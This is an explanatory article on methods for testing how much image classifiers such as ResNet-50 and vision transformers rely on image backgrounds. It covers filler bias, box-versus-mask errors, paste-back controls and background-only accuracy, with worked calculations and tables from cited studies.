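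The labels changed quickly in all three orders, even when the least important squares were blacked out first, so losing important pixels can't fully explain the changes. With half of the squares black, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph of a flatworm became "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. A grid of scattered black squares looks like a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the pattern of the filler.

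The researchers compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A transformer turns each square patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the researchers could delete the tokens of the missing squares instead of using filler. A convolutional network like ResNet-50 doesn't allow this, because its filters need a value at every position. With the tokens deleted, ViT-S usually kept its label or changed it to a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

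Deleting tokens explains only part of ViT-S's advantage over ResNet-50. With black squares, ViT-S still did better than ResNet-50, but worse than with deleted tokens. Fillers can also affect transformers. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a transformer trained on brain scans that changes its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" when black squares cover irrelevant areas, although the tumour remains visible.

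### What this means for flat colours and noise

Jain and colleagues also tried filling the squares with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per picture, and a separate random colour for every pixel. The results were close to those for black. The last of these fills is a form of noise, so replacing the background with noise can also cause missingness bias, even though noise doesn't show a different scene. Blurring the squares caused less bias, but it leaves some information about the background in the picture.

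A box-preserving test is probably less affected than these experiments, because it fills one continuous area and leaves the object whole. The bias was weaker for very large squares. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that blacking out random squares lowered ResNet-50's accuracy faster than blacking out the most important ones first. The important squares tend to be next to each other, so covering them creates a less maze-like pattern.

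A classifier is therefore unlikely to label a cow in a grey frame as a crossword, but it could choose another wrong class. A photograph inside a plain border looks a bit like a picture on a screen, and ImageNet has classes for televisions and monitors. The filler's colour can also bias the classifier towards a particular class. When Balasubramanian and Feizi covered objects with black, ResNet-50 often labelled prairie grouse as black grouse.

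The drop also depends on how the classifier was trained. Some training recipes cover random parts of the pictures with grey, and a ResNet-50 trained this way handled grey squares much better. If it also does better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on objects with grey backgrounds, the reason may only be that its training pictures contained more grey, rather than that it relies less on the background.

A tally of the predicted labels can help detect missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the classifier predicts each class before and after the change:

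bias = Σ q′_k · ln(q′_k / q_k)

Here q_k is the share of unmodified pictures that get label k, and q′_k is the share of modified pictures that get it. Suppose a classifier predicts each of 1,000 classes equally often, but after a grey fill it predicts "television" for 5.1% of the pictures and the other classes equally often. The sum is then about 0.15, compared with 0 if the shares hadn't changed. A high value doesn't prove missingness bias, since losing real background cues can also favour certain labels. But it would be hard to explain so many extra "television" predictions by the loss of backgrounds such as pastures.

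### Deleting the background instead of covering it

A researcher using a transformer can delete the background's tokens. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) says this causes no missingness bias. The evidence from Jain and colleagues mostly supports that, because training ViT-S with half of its tokens missing hardly changed how it responded to missing tokens.

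Boxes don't follow the grid of squares, so some squares contain both box and background. In the earlier example, the box runs from (44, 35) to (181, 189). Jain and colleagues delete a token if any part of its square is meant to be removed, which in this example would leave 64 squares and lose about 22% of the box. Keeping every square that touches the box would preserve the whole object, but also about 15% of the background.

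For convolutional networks, Balasubramanian and Feizi propose layer masking, which carries a map of the visible area through the network. It needs no retraining and works like this:

1. Before each filter runs, the program erases the hidden area and fills a narrow strip along its edge with averages of the neighbouring visible values. This avoids the sharp edge that a black or grey filler would create.
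2. The filter runs as usual.
3. The program updates the map. A position counts as visible if at least one of the values that went into it was visible.
4. After the last of these layers, the network averages its features over the whole picture. The program divides this average by the visible share, so that the hidden area doesn't dilute the object's features.

If 40% of the positions are visible and a feature averages 2 over them, its average over the whole picture is 0.8. Dividing by 0.4 restores it to 2.

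ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy under layer masking when half of the squares were removed at random. Averaged over all amounts of removal, its accuracy was 58% with layer masking, 24% with grey squares and 18% with black ones. The advantage was smaller when the removed pieces followed the natural edges in the picture, with 55% for layer masking, 46% for grey and 40% for black. It may be smaller still when the removed area is a single frame around a box.

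Layer masking would help estimate how much of the drop in a box test comes from the filler. If accuracy were 80% on the original photographs, 60% with a grey background and 70% with layer masking, about 10 of the 20 lost points would come from the grey. The other 10 would still be an imperfect measure of reliance on the background, because the network never trained on partial pictures.

Correcting the outputs is less suitable. Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged, multiply its output scores by a matrix, and add a constant for each class. They choose these numbers so that the corrected prediction for a masked picture matches the original prediction for the whole picture. This reduced missingness bias on medical data, where the aim was to explain predictions. In a background test, it could hide the classifier's reliance on background, which is what the test is meant to measure.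 If a classifier needs grass to output "cow", the correction would raise the score for "cow" when the grass is missing.

Retraining the classifier on masked pictures greatly reduced the bias in ResNet-50, but it has a similar drawback, because the retrained network may rely on the background more or less than the original did.

### Pasting an object back onto its own surroundings

Li checked whether pasting itself affects the classifier before measuring how much the hardest pairing of objects and backgrounds lowers accuracy. In this check, published in November 2026, a program cuts out each object, crops and resizes its original surroundings as it would any new background, and blends the object back onto them. Because the scene stays the same, any change in the classifier's answer must come from the processing.

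Each classifier labelled 800 original pictures and the 800 pasted versions. Li excluded a classifier from the main analysis of a set of photographs if its number of correct answers changed by more than 8 (one percentage point). Of the 20 evaluation classifiers, 18 passed on the first set, 14 on the second and all 20 on a third.

Pasting sometimes improved accuracy, and six of the eight excluded classifiers were left out for this reason. PoolFormer-S24, for example, mislabelled 9 pictures that it had labelled correctly before, but corrected 26 others. The extra resizing may have softened distracting details in the background, although the study doesn't test this.

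The limit of 8 applies to the net change, so larger losses and gains can offset each other. On the first set, MobileNetV3-Small lost 13 correct answers and gained 5, so it passed with a net loss of 8, though its predicted label changed on 33 pictures. A classifier can also fail by chance. If pasting changes 20 answers between right and wrong, each equally likely to go either way, the net change exceeds 8 about 4% of the time, so roughly one of 20 such classifiers would fail.

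The check is also lenient because an object's own surroundings already match its colour and lighting. A truck pasted back onto its road has a much less visible edge than the same truck pasted onto the sea. The check therefore measures the effect of blending and resizing, but not the effect of a mismatch between the object and a new scene.

Pasting the contents of a box back into the same photograph would be a useless check in a strict box-preserving test. Without blending or resizing, it gives m·x + (1 − m)·x = x, the original picture.

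A more informative control for a box test would fill the area outside the box with a mirror image of the same photograph. This keeps the scene and its general colours but breaks the lines that cross the edge of the box. It works best for central objects, because an object near one side would appear twice. In the worked example, the mirrored object spans columns 43 to 180, so the box hides almost all of it.

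### Softer edges

Li also tested whether the edge of the cut-out mattered. One version blurred the edge of the mask with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, which makes the transition more gradual. Another trimmed one pixel from around the mask, which removes some of the old background that may remain around the object.

| Edge | Classifiers | Drop with the ordinary edge | Drop with the changed edge | Change, with 90% interval |
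|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | All 20 | 6.5 | 6.2 | −0.3 (−1.1 to 0.4) |
| Shaved by one pixel | The 14 that passed | 6.6 | 6.8 | 0.2 (−0.4 to 0.9) |

(The first row measures the drop against the average of all combinations, and the second against random pairings.)

These small changes make it unlikely that the sharpness of the edge explains why some pairings are harder than others. They don't measure how much pasting lowers accuracy overall, because the hardest pairing is compared only with other composites, so a general loss from pasting would cancel out.

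Edge sharpness is only one possible mismatch between a pasted object and its new background. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists differences in lighting direction, shadows, colour, scale and perspective. It describes two common remedies but tests neither. Seamless cloning keeps the object's internal contrasts but makes its colours continuous with the new background, while learned harmonisation uses a neural network to adjust the object's appearance.

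Liao and Chen (2025), in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, blend the object and background with Laplacian pyramids. This method splits each picture into layers, from coarse shapes to fine detail, and joins the coarse layers over a wider strip than the fine ones. They choose background photographs that contain none of the classes under test. They avoid image generators because these sometimes added objects from those classes, such as a fish in the sea.

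All of these blending methods can change the object's pixels, at least near the edge. If accuracy then falls, those changes may be the cause, which the box-preserving test was meant to rule out. A researcher usually can't both keep the object unchanged and make the composite look natural, but running the test with and without blending would show whether the choice affects the result.

No single control covers every confound:

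| Control | Confound it removes or reduces | What can still affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare same-class with random-class backgrounds, as Xiao and colleagues do | Rough edges, tiling and traces of the old background | Damaged objects may make the background more influential |
| Use background photographs without objects from the test classes, as Liao and Chen do | A second object that is also a correct answer | Scenery that suggests a wrong class |
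| Tally the predicted labels before and after, as Sridhar and colleagues do | Reveals a filler that favours certain labels, but doesn't remove its effect | Lost background cues can also change the tally |
| Delete the background's tokens, as Jain and colleagues do | The filler, in transformers | Squares that lie partly inside the box |
| Layer masking, by Balasubramanian and Feizi | Most of the filler's effect, in convolutional networks | The network never trained on partial pictures |
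| Paste the object back onto its own surroundings, as Li does | Classifiers whose score changes with blending and resizing | Mismatched light and colour in a new scene |
| Fill the outside with a mirror image of the photograph | Loss of the object's own scene | Objects near one side appear twice |
| Blur or shave the edge of the mask, as Li does | A sharp edge or a rim of old background | Mismatched light, shadows and scale |

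## Does the box separate the object from its background?

A bounding box separates the two only roughly, because few objects are rectangular. Most boxes contain some background, and sometimes part of the foreground is outside the box. These errors move the measured accuracy drop in different directions:

| Error | What the test does by mistake | Usual effect on the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Background inside the box | Keeps some of the scenery | Smaller |
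| Part of the object outside the box | Replaces some of the object | Larger |
| Second object of the same class without a box | Replaces a whole object | Larger |
| Object of another class outside the box | Removes a competing answer | Smaller |

### Background inside the box

*Contemplating real-world object classification* gives figures for the first error, background left inside the box. In 1,000 photographs from ten COCO classes, such as chairs, boats and sheep, the object's box contained about 32.7% of the pixels, and about 58.1% of those belonged to the object. The object therefore covered about 19% of the picture, and background inside the box covered another 14%. A box-preserving test on these photographs would leave about a sixth of the background in place. This remaining background is also the nearest to the object, so it may matter more than its area suggests.

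How much of the box the object fills depends on its shape and angle. A ball fills about 79% of its box. A flute 200 pixels long and 20 pixels wide fills its box completely when it is horizontal, but only about 17% when it lies at 45 degrees, because the box is then a square about 156 pixels on each side. Replacing or noising everything outside the box can therefore lower the classifier's score by different amounts for two photographs of the same flute, simply because one box keeps far more of the background.

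Results from Xiao and colleagues suggest that the background between an object's outline and its box can matter a lot. They blacked out the whole box in one version of ImageNet-9 and only the area inside the GrabCut outline in another. A ResNet-50 trained on their larger nine-class dataset scored 34.0% with the box blacked out and 55.8% with the outlined area blacked out. The extra background can't account for all 22 points, because the blacked-out area also shows the object's shape, which is the explanation they favour. GrabCut may also have left parts of the object visible.

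Background in the box can also be unhelpful. Using the COCO photographs, Borji trained one ResNet-18 on whole pictures, one on boxes and one on objects cut out along their masks, then tested each on the kind of picture it was trained on. The models scored 66.9%, 78% and 80.3%, respectively. He suggests that boxes did worse than masks because a box can contain several objects. But the gap between boxes and masks is only about 7 of the 300 test photographs, so it could be due to chance.

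### Foreground outside the box

ImageNet's boxes rarely miss much of the object. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 200 photographs from each of ten categories and found that 99.2% of the boxes were visibly tight. In 2.1% of the photographs, at least one object had no box, usually because it was very small, blurry or in strong shadow. If every such omission turned a correct answer into an error, it would add only 2.1 percentage points to the drop in accuracy.

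Fatima and colleagues compared ImageNet's validation boxes with those of Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a text description. They measured the agreement by intersection over union:

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

The intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. If two boxes of equal height are 100 pixels wide and one is shifted 7 pixels to the right, they share 93 columns and cover 107 in total, so their IoU is about 0.87. The mean IoU in this comparison was 0.8675, and 139 of the 1,000 classes had a mean below 0.8. Fatima and colleagues conclude that most classes have correct boxes and that very little of the foreground class remains in the background.

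A box that is too large and one that is too small can have the same IoU. Suppose the detector's box is correct and the IoU is 0.87. If ImageNet's box surrounds it, 13% of ImageNet's box is surplus background, which makes the drop smaller. If ImageNet's box lies inside it, ImageNet's box misses 13% of the correct area, and the test may replace part of the object. The detector can also be wrong, so some of the disagreement may not be ImageNet's error.

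A high mean score is also weak evidence that no boxes are missing. A photograph with one well-boxed dog and one unboxed dog could still score highly, depending on how the comparison treats the extra dog. Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves such objects in the background, because it paints out only what has a box. The leftover dog is an extra cue for the correct label when the boxed dog keeps its own background, but it becomes a cue for the wrong label when that background is placed behind an object of another class. Both effects widen the accuracy gap between own and random backgrounds.

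The new boxes by Volkov and colleagues should reduce this problem, because their annotators tried to box every object that a viewer notices immediately. However, these boxes include more background than ImageNet's tight boxes do, because they have a moderate margin around the object and a group of five or more objects of one class gets a single box.

Their annotations also show how often another class is present. In one photograph originally labelled "computer mouse", they found a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone, among other things. In photographs with several valid labels, EVA-02 tended to predict the larger objects. Its prediction matched the largest object 58.8% of the time and the fifth largest 10.0%. If a classifier predicts "keyboard" for the mouse photograph, replacing the keyboard may correct the prediction, which would make the accuracy drop over the whole test set slightly smaller.

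### Are masks better?

An accurate mask removes the background inside the box, but automatic masking introduces errors. GrabCut failed to run on some of Xiao and colleagues' photographs. On others, it kept much of the background or selected an area that didn't contain the object. The researchers checked outlines by hand only in the test set.

Fatima and colleagues repeated their experiment with masks from Segment Anything. With the object 112 pixels wide and centred on its own inpainted background, ResNet-50 scored 72.4% with boxes and 55.2% with masks. They attribute the lower score mainly to poor masks for small and thin objects, such as insects. But a box also includes some of the original background, which may have helped the classifier, so the 17-point gap may not be due to mask errors alone.

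When these 112-pixel objects were moved to random backgrounds, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 16.6 points with boxes and 23.9 with masks. All five networks lost more with masks at this size, as one would expect if the background in the box helps preserve the label. At 56 pixels, all five lost less with masks, probably in part because their accuracy with masks was already low. With masks, ResNet-50 scored only 29.3% on the object's own background, so it couldn't have lost the 34.0 points it lost with boxes.

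Boxes cause the opposite problem when a researcher wants to remove the object and keep the context, because removing the box also removes the nearest background. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) tried removing either the box or the object's mask to build a model of context. Removing boxes worked much worse, and removing masks gave notable gains only on the *Spawrious* pictures, where the object's outline is trivial to find.

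Even a perfect box or mask reveals the object's size. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects on black backgrounds and tested it on pictures that showed only the background, with the box blacked out or filled in. The network was about 23% accurate, compared with 11% for guessing, apparently because the size of the filled area hinted at the class.

### Size and position

A strict box-preserving test doesn't move or resize the object, so neither change can cause the drop. Size and position still affect how large the drop is. The test by Fatima and colleagues varies size, position and background separately, with these results for a ResNet-50 that scores 80.2% on ordinary photographs:

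| Object width | Share of image | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 25% | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| 84 pixels | 14% | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| 56 pixels | 6% | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |

Shrinking a centred object from 112 to 56 pixels lowered accuracy by 26.6 points, even on its own background. Moving the object to the corner had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy by 2.2 points at the largest size and 9.1 at the smallest. This test used only one corner, whereas *ForAug* (2025) measures the effect of position more finely by comparing accuracy across the cells of a 3 by 3 grid.

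The drop in accuracy from a random background also depends on the object's size. For centred objects, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 16.6 points at 112 pixels, 38.8 at 84 and 34.0 at 56. The drop was smaller at 56 pixels than at 84 only because accuracy started lower. As a share of starting accuracy, it rose from 62% at 84 pixels to 74% at 56. A second ResNet-50, with a simpler training recipe and 76.1% accuracy on ordinary photographs, lost 19.3, 28.0 and 29.9 points at the same three sizes.

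The losses were much larger on the deliberately hard backgrounds. With objects at 112 pixels in the centre, the first ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 35.6%. With objects at 56 pixels in the corner, it labelled none of them correctly.

A test should therefore report the drop separately for different foreground areas. Suppose 80% of the objects in one test set fill a quarter of the picture and the rest fill a sixteenth, while another set has the opposite mix. Given the losses above for centred objects, the same ResNet-50 would lose about 20 points on the first set and 31 on the second. Someone who saw only these totals could conclude that the second set has more misleading backgrounds.

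When Fatima and colleagues painted out the objects, classes with small, off-centre objects tended to be easier to recognise from the remaining background, though the correlation was weak. A comparison between classes can therefore confuse the effect of object size with that of familiar scenery.

A useful table would give, for each range of foreground area, the number of photographs, the accuracy before and after changing the background, and the share of correct answers lost. It should also define foreground area, because estimates from the same ImageNet boxes differ. Fatima and colleagues estimate that objects fill about half of the image on average, while Russakovsky and colleagues report 35.8%. The figures may differ because Fatima and colleagues first average the box areas within each photograph, so a photograph with many small objects counts only once.

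### Predictions inside and outside the box

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, from June 2026, uses ImageNet's boxes to locate the evidence for a label within the picture. Many classifiers average a grid of features, often 7 by 7 cells, and pass the result to a linear layer, which computes the class scores. Because this layer is linear, applying it to each cell first and averaging afterwards gives the same scores:

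score of class k for the image = (1/N) · Σ score of class k in cell i

N is the number of cells. The highest score in a cell gives a prediction for that part of the picture, without retraining. The study counts every cell that touches a box as foreground. In the earlier example of a cropped photograph, the box covers 42% of the picture but touches 25 of the 49 cells, or 51%, so this rule counts even more background as foreground.

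| Network | Correct class in at least one box cell | Share of box cells correct | Same, with the outside covered | Correct class in at least one outside cell | Same, with the box covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 93.7% | 44.0% | 42.2% | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.3% | 33.7% | 33.5% | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 94.7% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | 94.2% | 75.2% | 76.0% | 89.2% | 35.8% |
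| MaxViT | 94.8% | 77.3% | 77.1% | 90.3% | 37.9% |

All five networks nearly always detected the correct class in at least one cell of the box, which is an easy standard to meet. Covering everything outside the box changed the share of correct box cells by less than two percentage points, so the evidence in the box seems to depend little on the rest of the scene. That evidence can still come from background inside the box.

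The network's label for an image can change even if the scores of the cells inside the box stay the same. Suppose the 25 box cells average 4 for "cow" and 1 for "television", and the other 24 cells average 1 for both. Averaged over all 49 cells, the image scores are about 2.5 for "cow" and 1.0 for "television". If a grey filler changes the outside cells' averages to 0 for "cow" and 5 for "television", the image scores become about 2.0 and 3.0, and the network outputs "television".

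Correct predictions outside the box may still depend on the object. Swin and MaxViT predicted the correct class in at least one cell outside the box in about 90% of photographs, but in only 36% to 38% when the object was covered. Patches exchange information in both networks, so a patch of grass may be classified correctly because of a cow elsewhere in the photograph. The remaining 36% to 38% may include real context, objects without boxes and errors caused by the covering itself. For some classes, covering the object raised ResNet-50's rate outside the box, from 33.3% to 71.8% for the jacamar, a tropical bird, and from 0% to 20% for soup bowls.

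### When is a box good enough?

A box is good enough to test whether the wider scene affects a classifier, or to compare classifiers on the same photographs. It works best for objects that fill most of their boxes, such as balls, televisions and trucks. Another advantage of ImageNet's boxes is that other researchers can use the same ones.

A mask is necessary when the background cue being tested is right next to the object, as with the web around a spider or the water around a duck. It is also necessary for comparing drops in performance between classes with very different shapes, since a box keeps far more background around a spider than around a truck. A person should draw or check the mask, especially for thin objects.

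A researcher who suspects that the box cuts off part of the object can repeat the test with a wider box. Adding 10 pixels on every side of the 137 by 154 box in the earlier example increases its area by 29%. A smaller drop with the wider box could mean that the tight box had cut off part of the object or that the extra background helped.

A researcher with accurate object masks for even a few hundred photographs can estimate how much reliance on background the box test misses. The researcher first replaces everything outside the box, then also replaces the background inside it. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% after the first step and to 64% after the second, the box test has missed 6 of the 16 percentage points lost, although the new edge along the object's outline may have caused some of that 6-point drop.

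## What can a classifier do with the background alone, and how often does it need it?

When a plain patch covers the object, ordinary ImageNet classifiers choose the correct label from 1,000 classes for roughly 1% to 10% of photographs. A network trained on such photographs reaches 14%. How often a classifier needs the background is harder to measure. The best-known estimate is 35% of photographs, but it comes from a network trained on a fairly small dataset and includes errors that the missing background may not have caused.

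### Why the two tests can disagree

The complementary test covers the inside of the bounding box and keeps the rest. With the same mask m and filler b as before, the test image is x″ = (1 − m)·x + m·b. If a classifier outputs "cow" for a pasture with a black rectangle in it, the pasture was probably enough to produce that label.

A classifier that loses accuracy in the box-preserving test won't necessarily do well with the background alone. For example, suppose a classifier adds up the evidence for "cow" from the animal and from its surroundings, and outputs "cow" if the total is above 2, the highest score of any other class.

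| Photograph | Evidence from the animal | Evidence from the surroundings | Whole picture | Animal alone | Surroundings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant cow in fog | 1.5 | 1.0 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Distant cow on a farm | 1.5 | 2.5 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Large cow on a farm | 3.0 | 2.5 | Right | Right | Right |
| Large cow by a wall | 3.0 | 0.5 | Right | Right | Wrong |

On a test set of distant cows in fog, removing the background would lower accuracy from 100% to 0%, but the classifier would also get every image wrong if it saw only the background. On a test set of large cows on farms, removing the background would not lower accuracy, even though the classifier could get every image right from the background alone. Replacing the background with another real one can also add evidence for a wrong class, which lowers accuracy even if the original background contributed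 nothing.

Xiao and colleagues tested two ResNet-50s on real pictures, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other on the larger nine-class dataset. The two models lose almost the same accuracy when objects are moved to random backgrounds (19.9 and 20.7 points), but with the object removed, the first classifies 17.8% of the pictures correctly and the second 43.6%.

### What a network can learn from backgrounds

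To find out how much information backgrounds contain, Zhu and colleagues trained separate copies of AlexNet on whole photographs, on objects cropped to their boxes, and on backgrounds with the boxes blacked out. They then tested every copy on all three kinds of picture:

| AlexNet trained on | Whole photographs | Objects alone | Backgrounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.19% | 50.73% | 3.83% |
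| Objects alone | 33.42% | 60.82% | 1.44% |
| Backgrounds alone | 4.26% | 1.69% | 14.41% |

The 14.41% reflects the information available in the backgrounds, and the 3.83% reflects how much of it an ordinary network extracts. The 14.41% probably underestimates the available information, because AlexNet is weak by later standards and had only 289,031 background images to learn from.

The ordinary network may use the background more than its 3.83% accuracy suggests. The copy trained on backgrounds certainly uses them, yet it scores only 4.26% on whole photographs, which still include all of the background. Something about the change from pictures with black rectangles to whole photographs lowers its accuracy by ten points. The ordinary network is tested on the opposite change and could lose accuracy for the same reason.

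The ImageNet-9 results support this explanation. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on backgrounds with a black box in place of the object and another on backgrounds with that box filled by tiled scenery. When the networks were tested on whole photographs instead, the first network's accuracy fell about 12 points, from 54.3% to 42.1%, and the second's fell only about one, from 50.3% to 49.1%. A black rectangle seems more disruptive than a crude patch of scenery.

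Much of the information in the background also seems to duplicate what the object provides. Zhu and colleagues gave the object to the network trained on objects and the background to the network trained on backgrounds, and took a weighted sum of their output scores. The background network scored 14.41% alone, but adding it to the object network raised accuracy by only 0.93 points, from 60.82% to 61.75%. A weighted sum is a crude way to combine two networks, so a better method might gain more.

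For a comparison with people, the researchers merged the 1,000 classes into 127. Volunteers who knew the 127 classes labelled 256 pictures, spending about two minutes on each:

| Test with 127 classes | AlexNet trained on that kind of picture | People |
|---|---|---|
| Objects alone | 75.32% | 81.25% |
| Backgrounds alone | 41.65% | 18.36% |

People classified 47 of the 256 background pictures correctly. The random error in that share is about five points either way, too small to explain the network's 23-point lead. But the network had trained on hundreds of thousands of blacked-out pictures, and the researchers mention no such practice for the volunteers. It would be fairer to compare people with the AlexNet trained on whole photographs. That network scored 73.16% on whole photographs with 127 classes, but the researchers don't report its 127-class score on backgrounds alone.

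The mix of classes may also have favoured the network, because merged classes can differ greatly in size. If one of them contained all 118 dog classes, for example, a network could be right on almost 12% of its test pictures by always answering "dog". The volunteers' 256 pictures covered all 127 classes, so the same answer might have been right much less often for them.

A background may carry no information about the class. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, uses the same kind of test to check whether lighting or shadows reveal the class in a task with almonds. Models trained on the original pictures, or on almonds against plain blue, were about 14% accurate when blue covered the almonds. A model trained on the pictures without almonds did poorly on every version. On such a dataset, a large accuracy drop after a background swap is very unlikely to come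 from losing a useful cue.

### What ordinary classifiers get from the background

Sehwag and colleagues covered the object in each of their 31,801 filtered ImageNet photographs with white, which they expected to influence the output less than random noise. ResNet-18 labelled 0.89% of the pictures correctly, ResNet-101 1.55%, and ResNeXt-101 32x48d, the largest ResNeXt they list, 5.88%. The networks all recognised some of the same pictures, and the more accurate networks also recognised some that the others missed.

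Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report higher figures in an appendix to *ImageNet-Hard*, a study of how zooming affects classification. They blacked out the objects' bounding boxes and tested six ordinary networks. AlexNet scored 3.66%, close to the 3.83% that Zhu and colleagues found. ResNet-18 scored 4.91%, ResNet-50 6.18%, and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 9.72%.

ResNet-18's score is therefore more than five times as high in one study as in the other. The choice of photographs probably explains much of this. Sehwag and colleagues had filtered out photographs with very small objects, which most networks could label from the background alone. Taesiri and colleagues mention no such filter. The two studies also used different filler, and black and white can each bias a network towards particular labels.

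Objects without a box also raise the scores. Sehwag and colleagues mention photographs in which only some of the ants have boxes, so a classifier that outputs "ant" may be recognising an unboxed ant. They suggest comparing each network with a baseline such as ResNet-18, on the assumption that these errors affect all networks. This makes comparisons between networks safer, but an absolute score of 5.88% can still partly reflect visible objects.

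Recent networks can also use backgrounds. Bersch and colleagues found in November 2026 that all 35 of their models did better than chance on background-only pictures. Top-5 accuracy, which counts a picture as correct if the right class is among the model's five most probable, was much higher than top-1 accuracy, so in many pictures the background narrows down the possible classes but isn't enough to identify the right one.

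With nine broad classes instead of 1,000, backgrounds go much further. These are the ImageNet-9 results for ResNet-50 on pictures in which tiled scenery covers the box:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on backgrounds alone |
|---|---|
| Whole photographs, all of ImageNet | 17.8% |
| Whole photographs, larger nine-class set | 43.6% |
| Whole photographs, smaller nine-class set | 40.5% |
| Backgrounds alone, smaller nine-class set | 50.3% |
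| Objects on black, smaller nine-class set | 22.6% |
| Objects on random backgrounds, smaller nine-class set | 14.6% |

Guessing among the nine classes would give 11.1%. Five networks trained on ImageNet scored between 11.9% and 20.7%, while five trained on the larger nine-class set scored between 41.5% and 45.7%. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because a network trained on ImageNet can also output one of the 630 classes that ImageNet-9 leaves out, such as lakeside. If such an answer counts as an error, the network can score below 11.1% even when it has learned something sensible about the scene.

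### The box gives away the object's size

The network trained on objects against a black background scored about 23% whether tiles or black covered the object's box, probably because the size of the box can hint at the object's class.

The network trained on objects with random backgrounds scored only about 15% on both kinds of picture. Its training images contained the same size information, but an object's size may be harder to measure against busy scenery than against black. The leak therefore depends on what the network learned, so no single correction works for every network.

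The ResNet-50 trained on the larger nine-class set reached 43.6% accuracy, which is 32.5 points above guessing. If it used the box as well as the network trained on black backgrounds did, the box's size alone would account for roughly 12 of those points. Subtracting 12 would not give the contribution of scenery, though, because scenery and size can both indicate the same class in the same picture.

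An object's silhouette reveals even more than a black box covering the object. A network trained and tested on pictures with the object's outline filled in black reached 70.9% accuracy, compared with 54.3% for black boxes, although the silhouette pictures also keep more of the background.

The 14.41% in the AlexNet experiment may come partly from a similar leak, since that network could learn from the size, shape and position of the black rectangles. Training another network on black rectangles against plain grey would be a useful control, because its accuracy would show how well the rectangles alone predict the class. Covering a randomly enlarged rectangle would also hide the object's exact size, but it would hide more of the background.

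### Picking the best of many zooms

Taesiri and colleagues also report that ViT-B/32 could classify 45.23% of ImageNet photographs from the background alone with the best zoom, compared with 13.38% with the standard crop and the same labels.

Each zoom resizes a picture to one of 36 sizes and crops it around one of nine points, which gives 324 versions. The picture counts as correctly classified if the network is right on at least one version. The background experiment used a smaller selection of zooms, 168 for this network and these labels.

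Trying many zooms raises the score even for a classifier that only guesses. With 1,000 equally likely classes and independent guesses, the probability of at least one correct guess in n tries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is 0.1% for one try, 15% for 168 tries and 28% for 324. If the guesses never repeat, the probability for 324 tries is 32.4%, which is the random baseline the researchers give for their full set.

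Luck can't easily explain the whole 45.23%. If ViT-B/32 were right on 13.38% of the pictures with the standard crop and guessed at random on the other 167 zooms, it would score about 27%. Some zooms probably help by enlarging an informative part of the scene. But picking the successful zoom requires knowing the correct label, so no classifier in actual use could reach this score that way.

The labels also raise the 45.23% figure. They come from ReaL, a later re-annotation of ImageNet that can accept several labels for one photograph, so a network can be marked correct for recognising a second object outside the box. With the original labels, ViT-B/32 scores 39.70% with the best zoom and 9.72% with the standard crop. The 9.72% is the better estimate of how often this network gets the label right from the background.

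### Do 35% of photographs need their background?

Background-only accuracy doesn't measure how often a classifier needs the background. A classifier can identify the large cow on a farm from the farm alone, but it doesn't need the farm because the cow is enough. Of the three claims about reliance in the first section, only need requires knowing whether the object would have been enough in the same photograph.

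In some photographs, the background is clearly needed. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* gives the example of a dog that is nearly impossible to identify without its owners in the picture. In another example, a spectacled bear's facial markings are partly hidden, and the surroundings make it easier to recognise. The background can also mislead, as with a cheetah in South Africa after a snowfall, where the snow suggests a snow leopard.

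Xiao and colleagues sort the ImageNet-9 test photographs by how one network classifies three versions of each: the unmodified photograph, the object on a background from a random class, and the tiled picture. The second version approximates the object alone, and the third approximates the background alone.

| Whole photograph | Object on random background | Background alone | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
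| Right | Wrong | Right | Background required |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Background and object required |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Background fools the network |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Background and object together fool it |
| Right | Right | Either | Background irrelevant |
| Wrong | Wrong | Either | Background irrelevant |

The distant cow on a farm would be in the first category and the distant cow in fog in the second. Together, these categories make up about 35% of the photographs, which is the share that the network gets right as whole photographs and wrong on random backgrounds. The background-only result doesn't affect this total because it only separates one category from the other.

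This network is a ResNet-50 trained on the smaller nine-class set. Its accuracies make it possible to check the figure:

| Training set | Unmodified | Same-class background | Random-class background | Black background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller nine-class set | 85.95% | 73.80% | 53.58% | 63.23% |
| Larger nine-class set | 96.32% | 89.90% | 75.60% | 84.12% |

The first network's accuracy is 32.4 points lower on images with random backgrounds than on unmodified photographs. This is the net change, so if the network went from right to wrong on 35% of the photographs, it must have gone from wrong to right on about 2.6%. The figures are consistent, but every problem with the composite images also affects the 35%.

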